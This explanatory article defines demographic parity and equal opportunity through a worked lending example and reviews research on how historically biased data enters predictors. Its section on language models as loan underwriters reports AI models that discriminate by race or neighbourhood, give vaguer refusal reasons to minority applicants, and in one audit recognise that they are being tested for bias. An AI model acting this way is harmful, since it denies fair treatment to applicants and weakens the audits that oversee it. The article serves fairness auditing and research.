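# Demographic parity and equal opportunity as fairness criteria for predictors trained on historically biased data

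## Approval rates, true positive rates and the two criteria

Demographic parity and equal opportunity are statistical criteria for judging whether a decision rule treats groups of people fairly. Demographic parity requires the rule to favour the same share of each group, so a bank that lends to 40% of its male applicants should lend to 40% of its female applicants. Equal opportunity requires this only among people who would do well if they got the chance, such as loan applicants who would repay. Computer scientists gave both criteria their current form between 2009 and 2016, and researchers now routinely report them when they evaluate automated decisions about credit, jobs or medical care.

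Many such decisions rest on rules that a computer has learned from records of past cases. If those records reflect earlier discrimination, the rule can repeat it, even after race or sex is deleted from the data. Both criteria therefore compare a rule's results across groups, whatever information the rule uses.

### Scores, cut-offs and a lending example

A predictor is a rule, learned from past cases, that assigns a score or a yes-or-no decision to new ones. A lender's predictor takes the facts on an application (income, debts, payment history) and returns a score, with higher scores indicating a better chance of repayment. The lender then chooses a cut-off and approves everyone who scores above it. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt explain in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning* that the scores of people who will repay usually overlap with those of people who will default,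 so any cut-off produces some errors. A low cut-off approves many people who will default, and a high one rejects many who would have repaid.

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, by which we compare groups. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications each from Group A and Group B, and its predictor sorts the applicants into three score bands. In both groups, 90% of applicants in the high band would repay, 60% in the middle band and 20% in the low band. The groups differ only in how many people fall into each band.

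| Score band | Would repay | Group A applicants | Group A repayers | Group B applicants | Group B repayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 600 | 540 | 300 | 270 |
| Middle | 60% | 300 | 180 | 300 | 180 |
| Low | 20% | 100 | 20 | 400 | 80 |
| All | | 1,000 | 740 | 1,000 | 530 |

The score in this example is calibrated within groups, which means that applicants with the same score have the same chance of repayment in every group. A loan officer who sees "middle band" on a file can expect a 60% chance of repayment without knowing the applicant's group.

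The lender earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 2 on each default. A loan to an applicant who repays with probability p therefore earns p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 on average, which is positive only when p is above two-thirds. On average, a loan in the high band earns 0.7, one in the middle band loses 0.2, and one in the low band loses 1.4. (These payoffs are similar to those in the simulation by Wattenberg and colleagues, where a repaid loan earns $300 and a default costs $700, so lending is profitable above a 70% chance of repayment.) A lender that cares only about profit will use the same cut-off for both groups, between the high and middle bands. It approves 600 people from Group A and 300 from Group B, for a profit of 630.

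### Four cells and four rates

Each applicant now has a decision and an outcome. Ŷ (read "Y-hat") usually denotes the decision, with Ŷ=1 for approval and Ŷ=0 for refusal. Y denotes the outcome, with Y=1 for someone who would repay and Y=0 for someone who would default. Y here means the true outcome, what the person would do with a loan, so it has a value even for people who never get one. The recorded outcome in the training data can differ from it.

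Two possible decisions and two possible outcomes make four cells for each group.

| | Group A, would repay | Group A, would default | Group B, would repay | Group B, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 540 | 60 | 270 | 30 |
| Refused | 200 | 200 | 260 | 440 |

"Positive" here means favourable to the applicant. Approved applicants who would repay are true positives, and those who would default are false positives. Refused applicants who would have repaid are false negatives, and those who would have defaulted are true negatives. Credit risk modellers often treat default as the positive outcome instead, so readers comparing published error rates need to check which convention applies.

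Four rates follow from the cells.

| Rate | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | All who would repay ÷ all applicants | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Approval rate | All approved ÷ all applicants | 60.0% | 30.0% |
| True positive rate | Approved who would repay ÷ all who would repay | 73.0% | 50.9% |
| False positive rate | Approved who would default ÷ all who would default | 23.1% | 6.4% |

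The base rate describes the applicants, so it stays the same wherever the lender puts the cut-off. The other three rates depend on the cut-off. If the lender lowered it to include the middle band, all three would rise in both groups.

### Demographic parity

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity or independence, requires equal approval rates across groups. In symbols:

P(Ŷ=1|A=0) = P(Ŷ=1|A=1)

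The italic *A* conventionally stands for the protected attribute. In the example, *A*=0 means the applicant is in Group A, and *A*=1 means the applicant is in Group B. The vertical bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the probability of approval given that the applicant is in Group A. The common cut-off approves 60% of Group A and 30% of Group B, so it fails demographic parity.

The same condition can be stated in other ways that are sometimes easier to grasp. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) point out that under statistical parity, a person's result reveals nothing about which group they belong to. The example violates this because a borrower picked at random is twice as likely to come from Group A as from Group B. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) prove that the criterion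 is also equivalent to proportional representation, which requires each group's share of the approvals to match its share of the applicants. Group B makes up half of the applicants but receives a third of the loans. According to Bargh and colleagues, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights uses proportional representation in its framework for assessing indirect discrimination when organisations use profiling to select people for closer investigation.

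The formula for demographic parity does not include repayment. In the loan example of *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026), approval must be statistically independent of gender, whatever the groups' past repayment rates. The paper extends the criterion to lenders that offer several loan tiers, where each tier must go to an equal share of every group.

It also describes a weaker version, conditional demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates only among people who share another trait, such as a credit score. The common cut-off passes this weaker test because the lender approves everyone in the high band and no one in the other two, regardless of group. A lender could report a 30-point gap or no gap at all from the same decisions, depending on whether it first sorts applicants by score. Conditioning on the score makes sense only if the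 score is a fair basis for telling applicants apart, which is often disputed when the data are historically biased.

### Equal opportunity

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates across groups:

P(Ŷ=1|Y=1,A=0) = P(Ŷ=1|Y=1,A=1)

The added condition Y=1 restricts the comparison to people who would repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) gave the criterion its present name in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Hardt (2016) put it in lending terms in an accompanying blog post, *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning*: among people who pay back their loans, the share whom the predictor rates "low risk" should not depend on race or gender.

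Equal opportunity does not restrict how the lender treats people who would default. A stricter criterion, equalized odds, requires both true positive rates and false positive rates to be equal across groups. The lender in the example meets neither requirement. It approves 73.0% of the people who would repay in Group A and 50.9% in Group B. The false positive rates differ more in relative terms, at 23.1% in Group A and 6.4% in Group B.

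The example fails equal opportunity, even though the score is calibrated and the lender applies the same cut-off to everyone, because creditworthy applicants in Group B are less likely to have high scores. In Group A, 540 of the 740 people who would repay are in the high band, compared with 270 of the 530 in Group B. The other 260 in Group B have middle or low scores, as do many people who would default, and the lender cannot tell them apart. The lender also refuses Group A applicants with those scores, but they make up a smaller share of that group's repayers. As a result, the lender refuses 49.1% of repayers in Group B and 27.0% in Group A.

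A common cut-off can produce gaps between groups even when their base rates are equal. In the simulation by Wattenberg and colleagues, a "blue" and an "orange" group are equally likely to repay, but their scores are distributed differently. When the bank uses the most profitable shared cut-off, the orange group gets fewer loans, and its creditworthy members are approved less often than those in the blue group.

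### Measuring the gaps

Exact equality is rare, so researchers usually report how far a predictor falls short of it. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses the standard measure of demographic parity, the absolute difference between the groups' approval rates, where zero means perfect parity. The corresponding measure for equal opportunity compares true positive rates. The lending example has a demographic parity gap of 30 percentage points and an equal opportunity gap of 22.

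A gap of zero is easy to achieve if nothing else matters. A lender that approves every applicant has approval rates and true positive rates of 100% in both groups, and a lender that refuses everyone has rates of 0%. Both lenders satisfy both criteria without using a predictor. In the example, however, approving everyone would turn the profit of 630 into a loss of 190. Researchers therefore treat the criteria as constraints and look for the rule that best serves another aim, such as accuracy or profit, while keeping the gap small.

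The two criteria refer only to decisions, outcomes and groups, so they apply to any kind of predictor. Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, used both to evaluate ten openly available language models on loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States. They turned each applicant's record into text, asked the model for a decision, and compared the results for men and women. Some formats that read more like ordinary sentences improved the predictions but widened the gaps between the sexes. This shows that the format of a record can affect the fairness of a decision, but the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how current systems would handle a loan application.

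### Where the criteria come from

Both criteria have forerunners in research on educational and employment tests. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) trace this work to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, after which psychologists began to ask how to measure whether a test discriminated. In 1971 Richard Darlington set out four possible criteria, one of which required test scores to be uncorrelated with group membership. Darlington called it "starkly simple" and did not dwell on it, but Hutchinson and Mitchell recognise it as demographic parity. Two years later Nancy Cole proposed that, of the people who would succeed, a test should select the same proportion in each group, which is equal opportunity. Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered the equivalent of equalized odds in 1976. The research then largely stopped, without agreement on which criterion was right.

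In *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, Calders and colleagues (2009) started from training data that contain an undesirable link between the outcome and an attribute such as sex. A predictor trained on such data will reproduce the link. They therefore aimed to train an accurate predictor that satisfies demographic parity, meaning that its decisions are statistically independent of the attribute, and proposed two ways to do so.

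Dwork and colleagues soon argued that equal approval rates can coexist with blatant unfairness to individuals, for instance if a firm picks the strongest candidates from one group and unqualified ones from the other. Hardt and colleagues repeated this objection and added that, if the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, one that approves exactly the people who would repay. In the lending example, such a predictor would approve 74% of Group A and 53% of Group B, but it would satisfy equal opportunity because the true positive rate would be 100% in both groups. Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity as replacements and tested them on US credit scores.

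### What it takes to check each criterion

An auditor can check demographic parity knowing only whom the lender approved and which group each applicant belongs to, without waiting for loans to fall due. Bargh and colleagues see this as a main reason the criterion is so common in practice and in legal guidance. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) likewise considers demographic parity especially relevant in fields such as credit and employment, where reliable outcomes are hard to obtain, and equal opportunity especially relevant in fields such as healthcare, where diagnoses are reasonably accurate and a missed one can do great harm.

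Even demographic parity, the simpler criterion to check, requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Most institutions that run audits have incomplete records of race, sex and other protected attributes, according to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025). Some never collected this information, and some of the people they assess decline to give it. If members of one group decline more often than others, the measured gap between groups may be wrong. Equal opportunity has the same problem because it also compares groups.

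Equal opportunity also requires data on outcomes, which brings two further difficulties. The first is that the estimate rests on fewer cases, because only people who would repay count towards the true positive rate. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) finds wider confidence intervals for equal opportunity than for statistical parity on two standard datasets, one of census records and one of criminal defendants. In the lending example, if we treat the applicants as a random sample from a larger population, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points for the gap in approval rates and about 5 for the gap in true positive rates. The difference hardly matters with 2,000 applicants, but it could for a small lender or a small minority group.

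The other, more serious difficulty is that a lender sees repayment outcomes only for the people it approves, even with a larger sample. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. Of the 900 people the lender in the example approves, 540 from Group A and 270 from Group B repay. That is 90% of the loans in each group, so the groups look alike on this measure. To calculate the true positive rates, the lender would also need to know how many of the people it refused would have repaid, which is 200 in Group A and 260 in Group B. It cannot observe these numbers because it made no loans to those people. An auditor can try to estimate them from earlier borrowers with similar scores, but the accuracy of the estimates depends on the lender's past records.

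## How past discrimination enters a predictor

A lender's predictor learns from the lender's past records. Discrimination can make those records wrong or incomplete. Even accurate records can reflect discrimination, because it can change how people in one group live and therefore how often they repay. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

### Biased human judgements

A predictor learns to predict a target, the outcome recorded for each past case. In some datasets the target is a person's judgement. A bank automating its loan officers' work might train a predictor on old applications marked "approved" or "refused". The predictor does best in training by reproducing the officers' decisions, so if they held one group to a higher standard, it will too.

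This is a form of label bias, meaning recorded outcomes are systematically wrong to one group's disadvantage. It also occurs outside lending. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* gives the examples of crime data, which police skew by concentrating on poorer neighbourhoods, and medical data, which miss illnesses in patients who have trouble getting care.

Alicia Munnell and colleagues (1996) used credit reports and lenders' worksheets to study US mortgage decisions from the early 1990s. They found that lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants about 8 percentage points more often than White applicants with similar finances. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, made a comparable estimate for recent years and found a gap of only 1 to 2 points. They attribute the fall to better compliance with fair lending law. A predictor trained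 to imitate the older decisions would therefore have learned a much stronger bias than one trained on recent decisions, and would have kept applying it after lenders had become less biased.

### A target that stands in for something else

Developers often cannot measure what they care about, so they predict something they can measure instead. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a case of this in American healthcare. Health systems use commercial predictors to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and primary care appointments. By industry estimates, such predictors score about 200 million people a year. The predictor in the study did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, on the assumption that the patients who cost most need the most help.

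The researchers compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. As a prediction of cost, the score was close to calibrated within each group. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to Black patients' lower trust in the health system and doctors' differing perceptions of them. Black patients therefore received lower scores than equally ill White patients. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

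Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on enrolment in two ways. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new predictors on the hospital's data, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The retrained predictors better indicate what a developer could achieve, since the simulation relied on knowing how ill each patient was. The predictor trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost predictor.

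Doctors could also enrol patients whose scores fell below the automatic threshold, but this corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores.

A lender faces the same problem when it decides what to count as a bad loan. Suppose borrowers in one group more often pay late but eventually pay in full. A predictor trained on late payments will underestimate how likely they are to repay in full, even if the records are accurate. The lender could not discover this by checking the score against late payments, just as the hospital could not have discovered its problem by checking its score against costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found the hospital's problem because they had separate measures of health, including blood pressure and blood sugar readings.

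### Missing outcomes for refused applicants

A lender can avoid copying its officers' judgements by training a predictor on repayment, but it only observes repayment for applicants the officers approved. These selective labels affect training and also make equal opportunity hard to check.

A lender that is too pessimistic about a group refuses its members and never finds out whether they would have repaid. This error can last much longer than excessive optimism, which the lender can correct after the people it approved default. A predictor trained on the lender's records has no repayment data for the refused group, so it must extrapolate from people who may differ from them.

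Selective labels can also make a group look better than it is. Suppose past officers approved Group B applicants in the middle band only if they had large savings, and nobody recorded the savings. Of the approved borrowers, 80% might repay, although only 60% of the whole band would. A predictor trained on these loans would overrate the other applicants in the band. Knowing that past officers discriminated is therefore not enough to tell whether the predictor will overrate or underrate the group.

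To study US mortgage applicants, Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, had to work around the missing outcomes for applicants who were refused. One of their methods was to look at these applicants' other debts, such as car loans. Among people who did get mortgages, default on other loans was highly correlated with default on the mortgage.

Their other method used the timing of bank examinations. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, US regulators examine whether banks serve all parts of their local communities, and banks tend to lend more just before an examination. The additional borrowers are people the bank would normally have narrowly refused, so their repayment indicates how other applicants near the cut-off would have repaid. It is weaker evidence about applicants far below the cut-off, so Blattner and Nelson had to estimate those applicants' default risk with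 a statistical model that assumes a normal distribution.

### Thin credit files

Someone who has had few loans has a short credit history, which lenders call a thin file. A score based on a thin file is noisier, so it predicts repayment less reliably. If one group had less access to credit in the past, more of its members will have thin files today.

Noise in a score can harm a group even if it doesn't lower the group's average score. Suppose the lender in the example had no scores and knew only each applicant's group. It would expect 74% of Group A and 53% of Group B to repay. Since it needs a repayment rate above two-thirds to make a profit, it would approve everyone in Group A and refuse everyone in Group B, including the 300 people whom a good score would place in the high band. A noisy score has a weaker version of this effect because it leads the lender to rely more on the group average.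 This hurts creditworthy applicants in a group whose average is below the cut-off and helps risky applicants in a group whose average is above it.

Blattner and Nelson measured the noise by linking credit reports for 50 million Americans to property records and background information. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a worse score than a randomly chosen repayer. The AUC was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income applicants than for others. In a separate model of lenders' decisions, they estimated that the standard deviation of the noise in scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for other applicants.

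Blattner and Nelson tested whether credit scores are less accurate for minority borrowers because the scoring formula suits the majority better. They trained separate formulas for each group and also gave minority borrowers more weight in training. Neither change narrowed the accuracy gap much, even with advanced machine learning and hundreds of features. Differences in the credit files, such as how many loans they covered and for how many years, explained about half of the gap. A better algorithm would therefore be of limited use without better information about the borrowers.

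Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise for all groups would reduce the disparity in mortgage approvals by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people who had been refused even though lending to them was efficient. They also note that the problem can perpetuate itself, because people refused credit today have less information in their files when they next apply. A lender that has stopped discriminating can therefore still refuse members of a group because other lenders refused them in the past.

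### Accurate records of unequal circumstances

Complete and correct records can still carry the effects of discrimination. Suppose two borrowers with the same salary and the same mortgage both lose their jobs for three months. One has savings and keeps up the payments, while the other has none and defaults. If discrimination in work or housing has left one group with less wealth, more of its members will be in the second borrower's position, and a predictor that rates them as riskier will be accurate.

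The base rates in the lending example are true outcomes, so no correction of the records would close the gap between 74% and 53%.

In the US mortgage data, Bhutta and colleagues found that Black applicants had an average credit score more than 40 points below that of White applicants. Black and Hispanic applicants also tended to borrow more relative to their means. Bhutta and colleagues attribute these differences at least partly to discrimination elsewhere, such as in the labour market, or to unequal treatment of earlier generations. Their study measured the differences in risk but not their causes, so it does not show how much of the gap comes from past discrimination.

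### Proxies for the protected attribute

Deleting the protected attribute before training, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness, often fails to correct for biased records because the remaining data contain proxies. These are features, or combinations of features, from which a predictor can infer the attribute. A job applicant's first name usually reveals their sex, and a person's browsing history can too. A predictor can use proxies without anyone having chosen them, because training gives weight to any feature that helps predict the recorded outcome. If the records are biased against a group, features that reveal membership in that group will help.

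Suppose that, in every score band, loan officers in the example wrongly recorded a third of Group B's repayers as bad risks. Group A's records are correct.

| Score band | Group A, recorded as repaying | Group B, would repay | Group B, recorded as repaying | Both groups together, recorded as repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Middle | 60% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Low | 20% | 20% | 13% | 15% |

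A model that can infer each applicant's group will estimate a 60% chance of repayment for Group B's high band. This is below the break-even point of two-thirds, so the lender refuses everyone in Group B. The true positive rate for Group B falls from 50.9% to zero. The lender also gives up 300 loans that would have earned 0.7 each, so its profit falls from 630 to 420, although it appears from its records to have avoided a loss.

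A model that cannot infer group can use only the combined figures. It estimates an 80% chance of repayment for everyone in the high band, so the lender approves the same 900 people as before. The false records still lower this estimate, but their effect is spread over both groups and is too small to change any decisions. If the officers had misrecorded more than 78% of Group B's repayers, the combined figure would fall below two-thirds and the lender would refuse everyone in both groups' high bands.

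Real proxies are usually imperfect, but an imperfect proxy can do almost as much damage as a perfect one. In a hypothetical city, 240 high-band applicants from Group B and 60 from Group A live in the eastern district, while 60 from Group B and 540 from Group A live in the western district. According to the records, 66% of the high-band applicants in the east repaid, just under the break-even point, compared with 87% in the west. A lender whose model uses addresses will therefore refuse everyone in the east. The lender approves 54% of Group A and 6% of Group B, even though the model isn't given anyone's group. The 60 high-band Group A applicants in the east are also refused because of false records about their neighbours.

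### An experiment with injected bias

In real data, several kinds of bias usually occur together, and nobody knows the true outcomes. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* avoids this difficulty by adding known amounts of bias to existing datasets. Five datasets contain records of incomes, employment, reoffending, local crime rates and German loans, and two contain chest X-rays and images of skin conditions. The researchers altered only the training data, so they could use the unchanged test data to see how each kind of bias affected the predictor's treatment of the original cases. The predictors did not receive the protected attribute as an input.

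The researchers created underrepresentation by deleting some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, and label bias by changing some or all of that group's positive recorded outcomes to negative. They measured the strength of proxies by training a second predictor to guess the protected attribute from the other features. Its AUC would be 0.5 if the features revealed nothing about the attribute and 1 if they separated the groups perfectly.

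The table shows the average equal opportunity gap in percentage points and orders the datasets by the strength of their proxies. The image results come from neural networks and the others from logistic regression.

| Dataset and attribute | Proxy strength (AUC) | Unaltered training data | Disadvantaged group deleted | 20% of its positive outcomes changed | All of its positive outcomes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
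| Chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Income, marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Local crime, ethnicity | 0.98 | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Income, sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| German loans, age | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Reoffending, race | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, ethnicity | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Deleting the whole disadvantaged group made little difference. The gap grew by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight comparisons, and in one it shrank. Changing the recorded outcomes did far more harm, especially where proxies were strong. When every positive outcome was changed, the gaps were 48 to 67 points in the four comparisons with the strongest proxies, and 15 and 9 points in the two with the weakest.

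The datasets differ in many other ways, so this pattern alone does not prove that proxies were responsible. To test this, the researchers also removed the features most closely related to the protected attribute, one at a time, from two of the datasets. As the proxies became weaker, label bias had less effect on the gap. In three datasets where label bias had a smaller effect, it also lowered the advantaged group's true positive rate. The same happens in the lending example when a model cannot tell the groups apart.

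*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* also suggests that if even a fifth of a group's positive outcomes are wrong, it may be better to leave the group out of training. The evidence for this is weaker. Leaving the group out reduced the gap in six of the eight comparisons, but in five of those six the reduction was smaller than the usual variation between repetitions of the experiment. In the German loan data, for example, the gap fell by 9 points, with a standard deviation of 17.

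The test data are also limited, because they are random samples of the original records, which may already contain label bias. The experiment therefore measures the effect of additional bias. Changing all of a group's positive outcomes is also far more extreme than the bias a lender is likely to find in its records. Changing 20% is more realistic, and in those tests the gap grew by 0 to 13 points. For the German loans, the only lending data in the experiment, the 3-point increase was not statistically significant.

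Underrepresentation in this sense differs from the thin files that Blattner and Nelson studied. Deleting people from the training data leaves the information about everyone else intact, whereas a thin file means the lender knows little about the applicant. A lender could add thousands of people with thin files to its training data and still be unable to tell which of them will repay.

### Human and algorithmic decisions in mortgage lending

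US lenders refused about 18% of Black mortgage applicants in 2018 and 2019, more than twice the rate for White applicants. To find out why, Bhutta and colleagues used confidential records that lenders must submit to the government, which include credit scores and other details missing from the public version. The records also include recommendations from automated underwriting systems, which check applications against the standards of the government-backed mortgage institutions. These systems are not allowed to use race or proxies such as neighbourhood.

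The automated systems recommended approving Black and Hispanic applicants less often than White ones, which explained part of the difference in refusals. Because lenders do not always follow the recommendations, Bhutta and colleagues also compared applicants with similar credit scores, debts, incomes and down payments. Among these, lenders refused Black applicants about 2 percentage points more often than White applicants, and Hispanic and Asian applicants about 1 point more often.

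Some of this remaining gap may reflect risks that lenders could see and researchers could not, such as low savings. To test this, Bhutta and colleagues ranked lenders by how strictly they treated White applicants with a given set of finances. If minority applicants have more of these hidden risks, strict lenders should refuse more of them than their recorded finances would predict. They found this pattern, and the gap was close to zero at the least strict lenders. Strict lenders' loans also performed better than recorded finances would predict, which suggests that these lenders were responding to real risks. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that even the gap of 1 to 2 points overstates how often lenders treat similar applicants differently because of race.

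That conclusion is narrow because comparing applicants with the same credit score cannot detect unfairness in the score itself. Blattner and Nelson's results indicate that scores are less reliable for minority applicants. The comparison also cannot show why one group has lower scores. Bhutta and colleagues explicitly exclude both questions from their study. Their results suggest that most of today's disparity enters lenders' decisions through information about the applicants. If so, replacing loan officers with an unbiased algorithm would remove only a small part of the disparity.

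*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* finds that minority applicants have less access to loans than otherwise identical White applicants, even with the same loan officer at the same bank. It finds almost no difference in what the two groups pay. Automated underwriting is associated with a smaller difference in access but a slightly larger difference in cost, though lenders that use it may differ from others in more than this.

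More accurate predictors can also affect groups differently. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, used US mortgage data to compare traditional statistical models of default with machine learning. They give two reasons why a more powerful model might change how groups fare. The model may be flexible enough to find real patterns that a simpler one misses, for instance that a large debt raises the risk of default mainly for people with unstable incomes. Or it may infer an excluded characteristic such as race from other features, which they call triangulation. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning.

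The effect of this on approvals is less clear. Blattner and Nelson cite an earlier version of the study as a warning that machine learning can reduce approval rates for disadvantaged groups. Bhutta and colleagues cite the published version as evidence that it could slightly reduce disparities in refusals. A group can gain less than others in estimated creditworthiness and still get more approvals, because approvals depend only on whether applicants near the cut-off end up above or below it.

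### Language models as loan underwriters

A language model learns from general text, so it may associate race with creditworthiness without being trained on a lender's records. Its developers usually also train it to avoid discrimination, which may cancel such associations or overcorrect for them. Researchers test for this by giving the model two loan applications that differ only in a detail that signals race. Demographic parity and equal opportunity instead compare groups of real applicants whose finances may differ.

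Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, made six versions of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications, pairing one of three credit scores with a statement that the applicant was Black or white. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. It recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants, and interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. For applicants with low credit scores, the approval gap was 13.3 points. Other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta produced similar patterns. In a sample of real mortgages, Black and white borrowers had similar rates of late payment, so the models' recommendations do not appear to reflect a real difference in risk.

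Lenders would not normally state an applicant's race, so the researchers also tested less direct signals. In a presentation of the same study, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) report an approval gap of 1.3 points when only the applicant's name suggested race. When the signal was a city with a large or small Black population, the gap was 0.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Recommended interest rates still differed by 0.10 points with names and 0.06 points with cities.

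*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect of neighbourhood. The study used real applications from five US states, all refused by lenders, and matched each applicant's neighbourhood with a mostly White one of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. This produced 8,373 pairs of applications with identical personal finances, which were used to test four small open models of a 2023–2024 type. On average, Meta's Llama 3.1 refused the version with the minority neighbourhood 12.0 percentage points more often. The gap was 8.8 points for a version of Llama adapted for finance, 4.1 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.6 for Mistral. The largest single gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 refused 54.7% of applications, against 34.0% for the matched White neighbourhoods.

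These numbers probably overstate what would happen at a real lender. The application stated the percentage of minority residents outright, a more direct signal than an address. It also left out credit scores and savings, which the public data do not include. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood.

The same study found differences in the reasons that the models gave for refusals. US lenders report these reasons with standard codes, including one for "other". When Mistral refused both versions of a New York application, it chose "other" for 51.3% of the versions with a Hispanic neighbourhood and 7.7% of those with a White one. The finance model cited credit history more often for applicants from minority neighbourhoods, although the applications contained none. An applicant who receives a vague or unfounded reason has more trouble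 correcting the problem or disputing the decision. Neither demographic parity nor equal opportunity would detect these differences in reasons, because both criteria compare only decisions.

Telling a model to be fair has had mixed results. In Bowen and colleagues' experiments, an instruction to "use no bias" eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap and reduced its interest rate gap by about 60%. Agarwal and colleagues tried three instructions. Telling Llama 3.1 to ignore the neighbourhood reduced its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair lending examiner increased the gap to 14.1. An instruction to comply with anti-discrimination law increased Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. Agarwal and colleagues did not use the message format that most of these models were trained on, which may have changed how the models responded. Even so, a lender could not assume that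 an instruction that works for one model will work for another.

Newer and larger models have done better, at least when a name is the only demographic signal. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports more than 40,000 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated, approved or ranked fictional job candidates, credit applicants and emergency patients whose files differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The order in which candidates appeared affected their ranking at least as much as any demographic signal did.

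The lending part of this test used only 12 basic credit files, and its ranking exercise could not rule out a penalty as large as one reported in earlier research. When the researchers showed a model identical files under names associated with different races and later asked what the request was for, it usually answered that it was a check for bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on disguised comparisons, in which they mixed the names among files of different quality.

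Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, also found no approval gap between mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name, but they could reverse decisions by amplifying the information about race that remained inside the models. Agarwal and colleagues used neighbourhood statistics, which are a stronger signal than names, but tested only small, older models. The audits therefore do not show how a current model would treat an application that describes a minority neighbourhood.

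## Why the two criteria conflict when repayment rates differ

If two groups would repay at different rates, a lender that approves the same share of each group will almost always approve a larger share of repayers in one group than in the other. This conflict is arithmetic, so it applies to loan officers as well as algorithms, and a more accurate predictor does not remove it. It also applies whether or not past discrimination caused the difference in repayment. All rates below refer to true outcomes.

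### How the rates fit together

Everyone the lender approves would either repay or default. Repayers make up a share of the group equal to its base rate, and the lender approves them at the true positive rate. Defaulters make up the rest of the group, and the lender approves them at the false positive rate. Therefore:

approval rate = true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

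In Group A, 74% would repay and 26% would default. Under the common cut-off, the lender approves 73.0% of those who would repay, which is 54% of the group, and 23.1% of those who would default, which is 6% of the group. It therefore approves 60% of Group A. In Group B, it approves 30% of the group, made up of 27% who would repay and 3% who would default.

The approval rate is thus an average of the true positive rate and the false positive rate, weighted according to the base rate. Demographic parity equalizes this average across groups, while equal opportunity equalizes only the true positive rate. When base rates differ, a lender can satisfy either criterion without satisfying the other.

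The equation also shows that a perfect predictor violates demographic parity when base rates differ. Its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero, so each group's approval rate equals its base rate. In the example, the two approval rates therefore differ by 21 percentage points. To approve 60% of both groups, a lender who could predict repayment perfectly would have to refuse 140 people in Group A who would repay and approve 70 in Group B who would default.

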